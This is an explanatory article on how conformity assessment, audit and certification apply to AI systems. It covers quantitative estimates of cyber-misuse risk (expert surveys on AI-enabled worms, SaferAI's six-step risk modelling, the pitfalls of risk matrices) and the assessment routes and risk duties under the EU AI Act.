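# Quantitative risk estimates in the conformity assessment and third-party audit of AI systems

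## What conformity assessment, audit and certification are

Conformity assessment is the formal demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets requirements set in advance. It concludes either that the requirements are met or that they are not. Manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies do this work for machinery, toys and medical devices. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, extends conformity assessment to the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Audit is one of the activities involved, and certification is one of the possible results.

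Estimates of the harm an AI system may do rarely fit that form. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters about self-spreading malware that destroys data. Assuming no further progress in AI, the experts' answers implied a risk of $2.4 billion a year from the first major attack, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. The survey then asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026, and the median forecaster gave 15%.

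Suppose a developer submits an estimate of $2.4 billion with that interval, and the assessor's rules cap expected damage at a hypothetical $5 billion a year. The central estimate is below the limit, but the top of the range is more than double it. The assessor still has to answer yes or no, and the estimate alone does not determine the answer.

### The activities and their names

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually called ISO/IEC 17000. ISO and IEC are the two bodies that write most international technical standards, and their 17000 series is for assessors. The two basic terms are "specified requirement" and "object". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. An object is whatever the requirement applies to, which can be a product, a service, an organisation, a set of data or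 a claim. A developer's risk estimate is a claim, so an assessor can examine it separately from the AI system it describes.

EU law uses nearly the same definition. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a 2008 regulation on accreditation, which defines conformity assessment as demonstrating *whether* an object fulfils its requirements. The AI Act's own definition, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, is narrower, covering only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A voluntary review of a chatbot against a published standard is therefore conformity assessment under the ISO/IEC definition but not under the Act's.

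The table lists the main activities, using the worm estimate as the example. Its last column follows *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC on how to assess AI.

| Activity | What the assessor does | In the worm case | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines a characteristic by a set procedure | Measures which hacking tasks the model can complete | ISO/IEC 17025 (laboratories) |
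| Inspection | Examines the object and judges it against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | Examines the safeguards on the released model and judges whether they are adequate | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Audit and certification of a management system | Gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed in advance | Checks whether the developer followed its own risk procedure | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
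| Verification | Confirms that a claim about past events or results is true | Confirms that the experts gave the answers in the file | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Validation | Confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible | Judges whether the forecast of damage is plausible | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Product certification | Attests, as a third party, that a product meets its requirements | Attests that the model meets the limit | ISO/IEC 17065 |

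The difference between verification and validation matters for risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models that turn an AI system's test scores into a forecast of yearly losses from cyberattacks. One input was the share of tasks a particular AI system had completed in a hacking benchmark, which was 55%. An assessor with the logs could verify that past result. The forecast concerns attacks that have not happened, so in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it can only be validated, and the strongest available finding is that it is plausible for its intended use.

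People who work on AI use some of these words more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside review of the most capable models, defines verification as confirming any specific claim, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. An audit under the proposal may confirm a company's own statements, compare its practice with a standard, or do both. An audit in the ISO/IEC sense always needs requirements set before it starts. Much of what the AI field calls evaluation is not conformity assessment, because nobody has stated what score would be good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against.

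A review of the results follows the testing or auditing, and then a decision. ISO/IEC define the decision as a conclusion that the evidence has, or has not, demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. A negative decision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system is unsafe. A system whose true risk is well below the limit can still fail if the evidence is too vague to show it. If the decision is positive, a statement of conformity is issued, which is called a declaration when it comes from the supplier and certification when it comes from a third party. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

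### Who assesses, and what they assess

First-party assessment is carried out by the supplier, or whoever else provides the object. The AI Act relies on first-party assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Second-party assessment is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a customer checking a supplier. Third-party assessment is carried out by someone independent of the supplier who has no user's interest in the object.

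ISO/IEC count a company's internal audit as first-party even if a hired consultant runs it, provided the company controls the work. They also count regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because those regulators represent users. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority, so a fee from the company under review does not by itself disqualify an assessor. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act because private bodies assess the providers they have contracts with.

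Assessments also differ in what they assess. Product assessment checks whether a specific version of a system meets its requirements, while management-system assessment checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A certificate under it is evidence about the organisation. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding system-level findings to such audits, states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing properties of an individual application, such as reliability, fairness and data protection.

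Auditing the organisation can provide assurance that examining the product alone cannot. CEN-CENELEC recall that, for software, medical device assessors working under the older European directives insisted on a full review of the maker's quality system (its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring). Nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on finished copies gave too little assurance, and assessors also needed evidence of how the maker developed and monitored the software. The same argument applies to AI models, whose range of possible inputs is even larger. But a good process is only indirect evidence about any one model, so the product needs to be examined too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) therefore recommends joint schemes that lead to two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product.

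### The chain of trust

Buyers and regulators who rely on a certificate usually know neither the developer nor the assessor. When the system works, it is because each participant is accountable to another. The steps for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are as follows.

1. Somebody states a requirement. A customer, say, wants its supplier to manage the risks of its AI systems.
2. A standard turns the requirement into clauses that an outsider can check. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment and lists thirty-eight controls, which are specific safeguards and practices.
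3. An assessor, here a certification body, audits the developer against those clauses. The assessor has rules of its own: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management-system certification in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a 2025 standard, for certifiers of AI management systems in particular.
4. An accreditation body examines the assessor. Accreditation is a formal attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a given task. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority, while in the United States a subsidiary of the standards institute ANSI is one of the bodies that accredit. Accreditation bodies work under ISO/IEC 17011 and recognise one another's work through international agreements.
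5. The assessor issues the certificate. It has a scope, and anything outside the scope remains unassessed.
6. Surveillance follows, meaning that the assessor repeats parts of the work to keep the certificate valid. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year. If the developer stops meeting the requirements, the assessor can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

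European product law adds harmonised standards and notified bodies. A standard is "harmonised" if the European Commission has requested it and the EU's Official Journal has cited it. A product that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirements. Where the law requires an outside assessor, that assessor must be a notified body. According to definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur has compiled from the AI Act, a national authority assesses and designates the body, notifies it under the Act (hence the name), and then monitors it. Under the AI Act, a notified body must refuse a certificate to a system that does not meet the requirements, and give its reasons.

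The later steps in the chain add nothing to what the standard requires, so if the standard sets no limit on risk, they do not set one either. Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent to audit a management system, but not that the assessor can judge a forecast of damage from a computer worm, unless the accreditation covers that task.

### Risk and residual risk

The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The definition leaves open how to combine them. The commonest way is to multiply each possible amount of harm by its probability and add up the results:

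expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each h is an amount of harm and each p its probability. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $100 million then come out equal, at $100 million, although few regulators would treat them alike.

Very unlikely events can also account for much of the expected harm. For worm damage in 2026 without further AI progress, the median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey gave a 20% probability to a total between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.095% to a total between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we use the geometric midpoint of each band, the higher band contributes about $3 billion to the expected harm, almost fifty times the $63 million from the lower one. Halstead and Righetti found the totals from this method implausibly high and put more weight on their other estimates.

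Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and it is usually what an assessor has to judge. The 41% in the worm survey applies to a model that the developer lets anyone download and run without safeguards, so it is not a residual risk. Respondents also considered two more cautious ways of releasing the model. The median respondents expected both to lower the risk, but individual answers differed widely on how much. An estimate of residual risk therefore combines the uncertainty in the original figure with uncertainty about the effect of the safeguards. Instead of making such an estimate, many AI developers test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that this practice never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

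### Three questions for an assessor

An assessor asked whether a developer has dealt with a risk may have to answer any of at least three questions: whether the developer followed a risk process, whether the resulting estimate is sound, and whether the risk is acceptable. A yes to one implies nothing about the others. For example, a firm can follow its procedure faithfully and still produce a poor estimate, and a sound estimate can show that the risk is intolerable.

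Management-system audits are designed to address the process question. Auditors use documents and interviews to check that the method was written down, that there is a record of who supplied each judgement, and that someone reviewed the result. For the cyberattack models, an auditor could establish that Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, that nine took part, and that these nine gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The forecast could still be wrong even if every step was properly carried out and documented.

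Judging whether the estimate is sound requires someone who understands the subject as well as the procedure. In one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from their human experts with those from a language model playing the part of experts. The humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. At least one set must be far off, and an auditor could not tell which from records of how each was produced. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

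SaferAI, the organisation behind the models, argues in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that explicit numbers at least make safety claims auditable, because critics can challenge specific assumptions. A researcher who replied to the post agreed that asking experts to explain their predictions helps auditing, but doubted that the modelling improves the answer. A model built for legibility may leave out what matters most, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and defenders spending more as losses grow. SaferAI conceded that its models treat the factors as independent, and it has not yet checked the models against real incidents. The objection seems right about soundness, because laying out the assumptions makes errors easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them.

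Whether a risk is acceptable depends on a value judgement that evidence about the model cannot supply. Two assessors may agree on the $2.4 billion estimate and its interval but reach different conclusions because one applies a limit of $5 billion and the other a limit of $1 billion. If a legislature, a regulator or the developer has already set the limit, the assessor only has to apply it, though this is difficult when the limit falls within the interval. If the rule requires only that the risk be "acceptable", the assessor has to use professional judgement. ISO/IEC's definition of inspection permits this for general requirements, but it means that a private body decides how much danger the public should bear.

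## Kinds of risk number and how an estimate of harm is made

Most numbers in a developer's safety file are not estimates of harm. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant is good at finding security flaws, and its developer worries that criminals will use it to attack companies. The developer's file for the assessor contains the five figures in this table.

| Kind of number | Figure in the file | What it states | What it leaves open |
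|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | The misuse filter missed 4% of malicious requests in a test | How often a component failed under test conditions | How often criminals will try, and what a miss costs |
| Capability score | The assistant solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks | What the assistant managed in a test | What else it can do, and whether anyone will use it that way |
| Ordinal risk score | Likelihood 3 × severity 4 = 12 out of 25 | A place in the developer's ranking of risks | Any probability or amount of money |
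| Quantitative risk estimate | Expected losses of $96 million a year, range $32 million to $288 million | How much harm to expect, and how uncertain that is | Whether the harm is acceptable |
| Degree of confidence | 90% confidence that yearly losses will stay below $300 million | How strongly somebody believes a claim | How bad things get if the claim is false |

None of these can replace another without further assumptions. For instance, an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each try independently had that 4% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of twenty tries succeeded would be 56%. This is still only the probability of getting past the filter, and most of what determines the harm happens afterwards.

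Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a capability benchmark can only establish a lower bound on what a system can do, because testers may have failed to draw out all of its abilities. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the score. Going from 20 solved tasks to 22 might make no difference to a criminal, or it might provide the one skill they lacked.

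Degrees of confidence often appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine the probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that high confidence in the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% for the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.5% for each claim. The claims also may not be independent, since one unnoticed flaw in the testing could undermine several at once.

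A single sentence can mix several kinds of number. For example, Murray and colleagues would like risk models to support the claim that, if an AI model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. This combines a capability score, a degree of confidence and a quantitative risk estimate. An assessor could check the score against test logs within a day, but would need a model of criminal behaviour to check the $1 billion estimate.

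### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Ordinal scores are quick to produce and need no data. An assessor rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings. The grid of possible results is called a risk matrix. The ratings are only ranks, so their product may not order risks the same way as the product of the actual probability and severity.

Suppose likelihood level 2 covers yearly probabilities from 1% to 10%, and level 3 from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that severity level 3 covers losses from $1 million to $10 million, and level 4 from $10 million to $100 million. Here are two invented risks on these scales.

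| Risk | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 11% | $1.1 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | $121,000 |
| Factory shutdown | 9% | $90 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $8.1 million |

The matrix ranks the data leak first, although its expected loss is about 67 times smaller. Risks with the same score can also have very different expected losses. A 29% chance of losing $9 million scores 9, the same as the data leak, but its expected loss is $2.6 million, more than twenty times as much.

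The risk analyst Tony Cox set out such faults in 2008. Eight to Late (2009), a blog on project management, explains one of his more surprising results, that a random ranking can beat the matrix when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores probability and impact from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as low, and the probability of each risk is 0.75 minus its impact. A risk with impact 0.4 then has probability 0.35, so the matrix rates it "low", and its expected loss, the product of the two, is 0.14. A risk with impact 0.1 has probability 0.65, so the matrix rates it "medium", but its expected loss is only 0.065. In fact, no "medium" risk in this example has a higher expected loss than any "low" one. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong, while a random ranking would get half of them right on average.

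Eight to Late adds that this pattern is quite common. AI systems seem likely to show it too, since a chatbot may give a wrong answer every minute and contribute to a major attack once in ten years, if ever. A matrix can still help a firm decide which of two hundred risks to look at first, but not whether expected losses are below a dollar limit.

### A worked example in dollars

The $96 million in the table is the product of four quantities, all of them invented:

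expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

With the assistant, 200 attackers make 8 attempts a year each, 3% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. This gives 1,600 attempts, 48 successes and $96 million in losses a year. Without AI, the same 200 attackers make 5 attempts each and succeed 2% of the time, which gives 20 successes and $40 million in losses. The difference of $56 million is the marginal risk, the part that AI adds. Losses with the assistant are 2.4 times the baseline because attempts rise by a factor of 1.6 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5.

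If the success rate with AI is known only to lie between 1% and 9%, and the other inputs stay fixed, the estimate runs from $32 million to $288 million. At any success rate under 1.25%, attackers with the assistant would do less damage than the $40 million baseline for attackers without it, so on these figures alone the developer could not rule out that AI reduces the harm. That conclusion is probably too generous to the developer, because if success rates with AI turn out low due to companies defending themselves better than expected, the baseline is too high as well. To estimate what AI adds, an analyst has to vary the baseline along with the success rate with AI.

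The example also assumes that every attacker has free use of the assistant. Suppose instead that safeguards block three in four attackers, who carry on without AI. The 50 who can still use the assistant cause $24 million in losses and the other 150 cause $30 million, so the residual risk is $54 million. Taking a quarter of $96 million would give only $24 million, because it leaves out the losses caused by the blocked attackers.

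### SaferAI's six steps

A real estimate needs a source for each of these inputs. SaferAI has published a method for supplying them, and its companion study of AI-assisted cyberattacks is the fullest application of that method so far.

The first step is to choose scenarios, because nobody can model every attack. Murray and colleagues describe attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and what type of attack it is. Their example categories allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into heavily guarded defence systems, and prefer types of attack that have been common in the past and that AI could plausibly help with. In the cyber study this left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The preference for familiar attacks counts against those that only AI makes possible, since they have no history. Murray and colleagues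 accept this because they think such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

Step two breaks each scenario down into the four quantities of the worked example, and then breaks the probability of success down further into stages. For an attack that fails if any stage fails, the overall probability is a product:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage n, given stage n−1)

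If an attacker can try two independent ways through a stage, the probability of passing that stage is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). In a long chain, small improvements at every stage greatly raise the overall probability of success. Ten stages with a 70% chance each give an overall probability of 2.8%; if AI raises each chance to 75%, the overall probability doubles to 5.6%.

How finely to divide an attack into stages is a matter of judgement. Fine divisions suit both experts, who find narrow questions easier, and benchmarks, which tend to test narrow skills. But a detailed chain leaves out routes that an expert might have considered if asked about the whole attack. Experts may also imagine different routes for the same stage, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that could not happen.

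In step three, the analysts estimate the baseline, which is the loss if attackers make no significant use of AI. They use crime statistics, case studies and surveys of victims, and a specialist reviews each model. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the cyber study assumes ten criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year. To check this, Murray and colleagues scaled the implied ransom income up to the whole population of such criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with recorded worldwide payments of $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the order of magnitude is right, but it doesn't validate the individual inputs, because too many attempts and too low a success rate could cancel out.

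SaferAI also tested one of its reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is weak evidence because only one reviewer was tested, but few developers of risk models seem to run similar tests.

Step four is to find measurable signs of what an AI system can do, which Murray and colleagues call key risk indicators. They use benchmarks for this. Incident reports or controlled trials with human attackers might be better evidence, but incident reports are scarce, and trials are expensive and go out of date with each new model. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, selected after a screening of more than twenty: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither covers everything in the risk models. For example, the size of a ransom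 is tied to Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve encryption, but Murray and colleagues concede that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

Step five uses expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, to connect the indicators to the quantities in the model. The analysts pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask experts what the success rate at a given stage of the attack would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the system. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a probability that the true value lies between the two bounds. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop led by practised forecasters and answer again. The analysts use the answers to build a lookup table from benchmark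 performance to risk, which they can reuse when a new AI model comes out.

Collecting estimates from experts is a lot of work. The small-company ransomware model has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give fifty sets of estimates twice. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five security experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

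Step six combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. In the cyber study, it did this 100,000 times. The results form a distribution, from which the analysts can calculate an average, a range or the probability of exceeding a given amount.

Simulation matters because multiplying the ends of the input ranges usually gives too wide a range for the total. Suppose each of the four inputs in the $96 million example has a 90% chance of lying between a third of its central value and three times that value. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $1.2 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $7.8 billion. If the inputs are independent, however, four extremes rarely coincide, and if their logarithms also follow a bell curve, 90% of the totals fall between about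 $11 million and $860 million. If the inputs always rose and fell together, the range would again be $1.2 million to $7.8 billion. Much of the apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that the inputs are independent. SaferAI's simulation preserves some dependence, since each round takes all its values from the same expert, and an expert who is pessimistic about one quantity may be pessimistic about the others.

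The shape of a range also affects the average. For quantities such as money, SaferAI uses a distribution with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If the loss per success is most likely $2 million but could be between $1 million and $9 million, the mean is $3 million. The estimate in the worked example then rises from $96 million to $144 million, even though the most likely loss per success is still $2 million. An assessor who sees a single figure therefore needs to know whether it is the most likely value, the median or the mean.

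### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks. That system is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026.

In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the losses. The language model's written reasons include the possibility that the tools of 2025 mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. According to Murray and colleagues, the estimates also fell because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. In the worked example, narrowing the range for the loss per success from $1–9 million to $1–3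 million lowers the estimate from $144 million to $96 million, although the most likely value is still $2 million. The apparent benefit of AI here therefore comes at least partly from how the ranges were drawn.

The study divided the increase among the factors that produced it using Shapley values, a method for sharing out a total among its contributing factors. When factors multiply, each one's share follows the logarithm of its increase. In the worked example, the rise in attempts would account for 54% of the increase and the higher success rate for 46%. In the study, the main driver differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

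The simulated experts' answers give a very wide range for yearly losses from ransomware attacks on small companies, given the AI available in October 2025. The 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. The most likely value is $103 million, close to the baseline of $102 million, but the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their closeness does not show that AI adds nothing to the losses.

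Human experts would probably have given an even wider range, because the language model's answers varied less than theirs in the small-company scenario, the only one that both groups estimated. The language model's probabilities were close to the human estimates, within 6% on average and never more than 15% apart. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so two that are each 70% lower make the total eleven times lower. This helps to explain how the two groups could agree about most stages of an attack and still differ by more than a factor of ten on the overall increase in risk.

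The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that such a system could solve all the easier ones too. The human answers also had problems. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline figure the study supplied, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their answers were far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their uncertainty sensibly and others hardly at all.

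Murray and colleagues suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This is reasonable where an error affects both sides of a comparison equally. Using the results to estimate how much risk grows as AI improves is less safe, because the gap between the human experts' estimates and the language model's widened as the tasks got harder. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the model's.

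All nine models have other limits. They hold defences constant while attackers improve, and they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average losses, so the models may miss rare attacks that cause enormous damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount to an average loss. SaferAI expects the method to carry over to biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, but makes no such claim for bias or effects on jobs.

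### Orders of magnitude instead of dollars

With ranges this wide, an estimate of $96 million may look more precise than the evidence allows. Wisakanto and colleagues would give a band instead. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a family of techniques that engineers developed for spaceflight and nuclear power. In a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, give each failure a probability, and add up the probabilities of the sequences. The approach works well when a system's parts have known failure rates.

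Wisakanto and colleagues compare a modern AI model with an electricity grid. An analyst can draw the grid's generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in that way, and retraining may change its behaviour after the assessment. In their method, assessors therefore start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then place each path to harm in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

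Murray and colleagues summarise the calculation that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If the three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 2%, the result would be one in a thousand. Because this formula has only three terms, it is quicker to apply to a long list of risks than SaferAI's method, which follows an attack stage by stage. It needs to be quick because the framework calls for a much wider search for hazards. Murray and colleagues consider the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

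The framework's final output looks like a risk matrix, with ten levels of risk. Unlike a 1-to-5 matrix, it defines the odds for every likelihood level, so two assessors who choose the same level mean the same thing. Order-of-magnitude bands can still produce the errors that Cox described, but they limit the size of those errors. If each level is ten times the one below, an assessor can add the likelihood and severity levels, just as multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. Two risks with the same sum can differ in expected loss by up to a factor of 100, and a risk with a higher sum can have a smaller expected loss. For example, an 11% chance of losing $11 million ranks one level above a 9% chance of losing $90 million, but its expected loss is $1.2 million, compared with $8.1 million. A risk is certain to have the larger expected loss only if its sum is at least two levels higher.

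Estimates near the edge of a band are still difficult to classify. With boundaries at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, the $96 million estimate falls just inside the lower band, but its range of $32 million to $288 million covers parts of both. An estimate of $104 million would fall in the upper band, together with one of $900 million. Each band spans a factor of ten, about the same as the range in the worked example, where the top is nine times the bottom. In the ransomware scenario that factor is 200, so even a single order-of-magnitude band would overstate the precision of the estimate.

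### Asking about the parts or about the whole

Both methods assume that people judge the parts of a question better than the whole. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the researcher who doubted the value of the modelling suggested instead describing a new AI system to security experts and asking what yearly damage they expect. SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed on them more readily. It also cited a textbook on elicitation whose sources, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, favour breaking questions down.

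The researcher didn't accept agreement among experts as an argument. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked one broad question may each picture a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or have answered different questions. Both points seem right. Narrow questions reduce misunderstandings between experts, but they cannot correct a model that leaves out something important.

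Other researchers do forecast the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts predict cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Part of this forecast can later be checked against the FBI's yearly figure for reported losses, which was $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. However, a forecast of all cybercrime is little help in assessing one product, because it does not separate the contribution of a single model or safeguard.

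The worm survey by Halstead and Righetti falls between the two approaches. Experts estimated total damage, but the question was tied to one specific capability. When they assumed that capability became widely available, the median probability of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold. A developer could test a model for the capability and then look up the corresponding estimate, without modeling the stages of an attack. The survey is less useful for deciding which stage to defend, which is the main use of SaferAI's breakdown.

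SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of answer for the same scenario and use the direct estimates to find where its models are unrealistic. It has not done so yet because it lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. If the direct estimates were $300 million and the model gave $96 million, the analysts would have a reason to look for missing routes to harm, or for inputs that rise together, before anyone compared either figure with a limit. The comparison alone would not show which figure was right.

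## How the EU AI Act uses risk evidence in conformity assessment

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to estimate its risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act does not specify what probability or amount of harm is acceptable. For most high-risk uses, the provider also judges its own evidence, with no outside assessor.

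These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were late, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

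Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Selling one copy before the relevant date is enough for the exemption, so a provider that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without a conformity assessment.

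### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to an assessment procedure, mainly according to why the Act classes it as high-risk.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, law enforcement and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) that fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
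| Biometric systems for which standards are missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys (Section A of Annex I) | The product's existing procedure, with additions from the AI Act | Whoever assesses the product, usually a notified body |

A system that belongs to both annexes follows the product's procedure. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* sets out. This public authority otherwise checks products already on sale. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

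Article 43 does not apply to cars and aircraft, which fall under Section B of Annex I. The laws for those sectors are eventually supposed to incorporate the AI Act's requirements. The EU also moved machinery into Section B in the Omnibus, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### The evidence a provider has to produce

Suppose a company sells software that rejects some job applications and passes the rest to a recruiter. Its customers receive 20,000 applications a year from qualified people, half of them women. In tests, the software wrongly rejected 4% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. At those rates, it rejects 400 qualified men and 800 qualified women a year.

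The European Commission's *Article 9* governs what the provider must do about this result. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, take measures against them, and reconsider them as data from actual use arrive. These requirements focus much more on whether the provider has followed and maintained a risk process than on whether its estimates are sound. The article does not define what makes an estimate good, nor does it require a probability or a number of people affected. A matrix entry such as "likelihood 3, severity 3" might therefore pass as an estimate, despite the errors that such scores can cause.

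Paragraph 5 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who decides this or set a limit. Whatever the limit, the same paragraph also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If the company knows how to bring the error rate for women down to 5%, it probably cannot leave it at 8% just because 8% is within its own limit. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to read "acceptable residual risk" in the light of proportionality and of the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, the cost of a further improvement would count as well as its feasibility.

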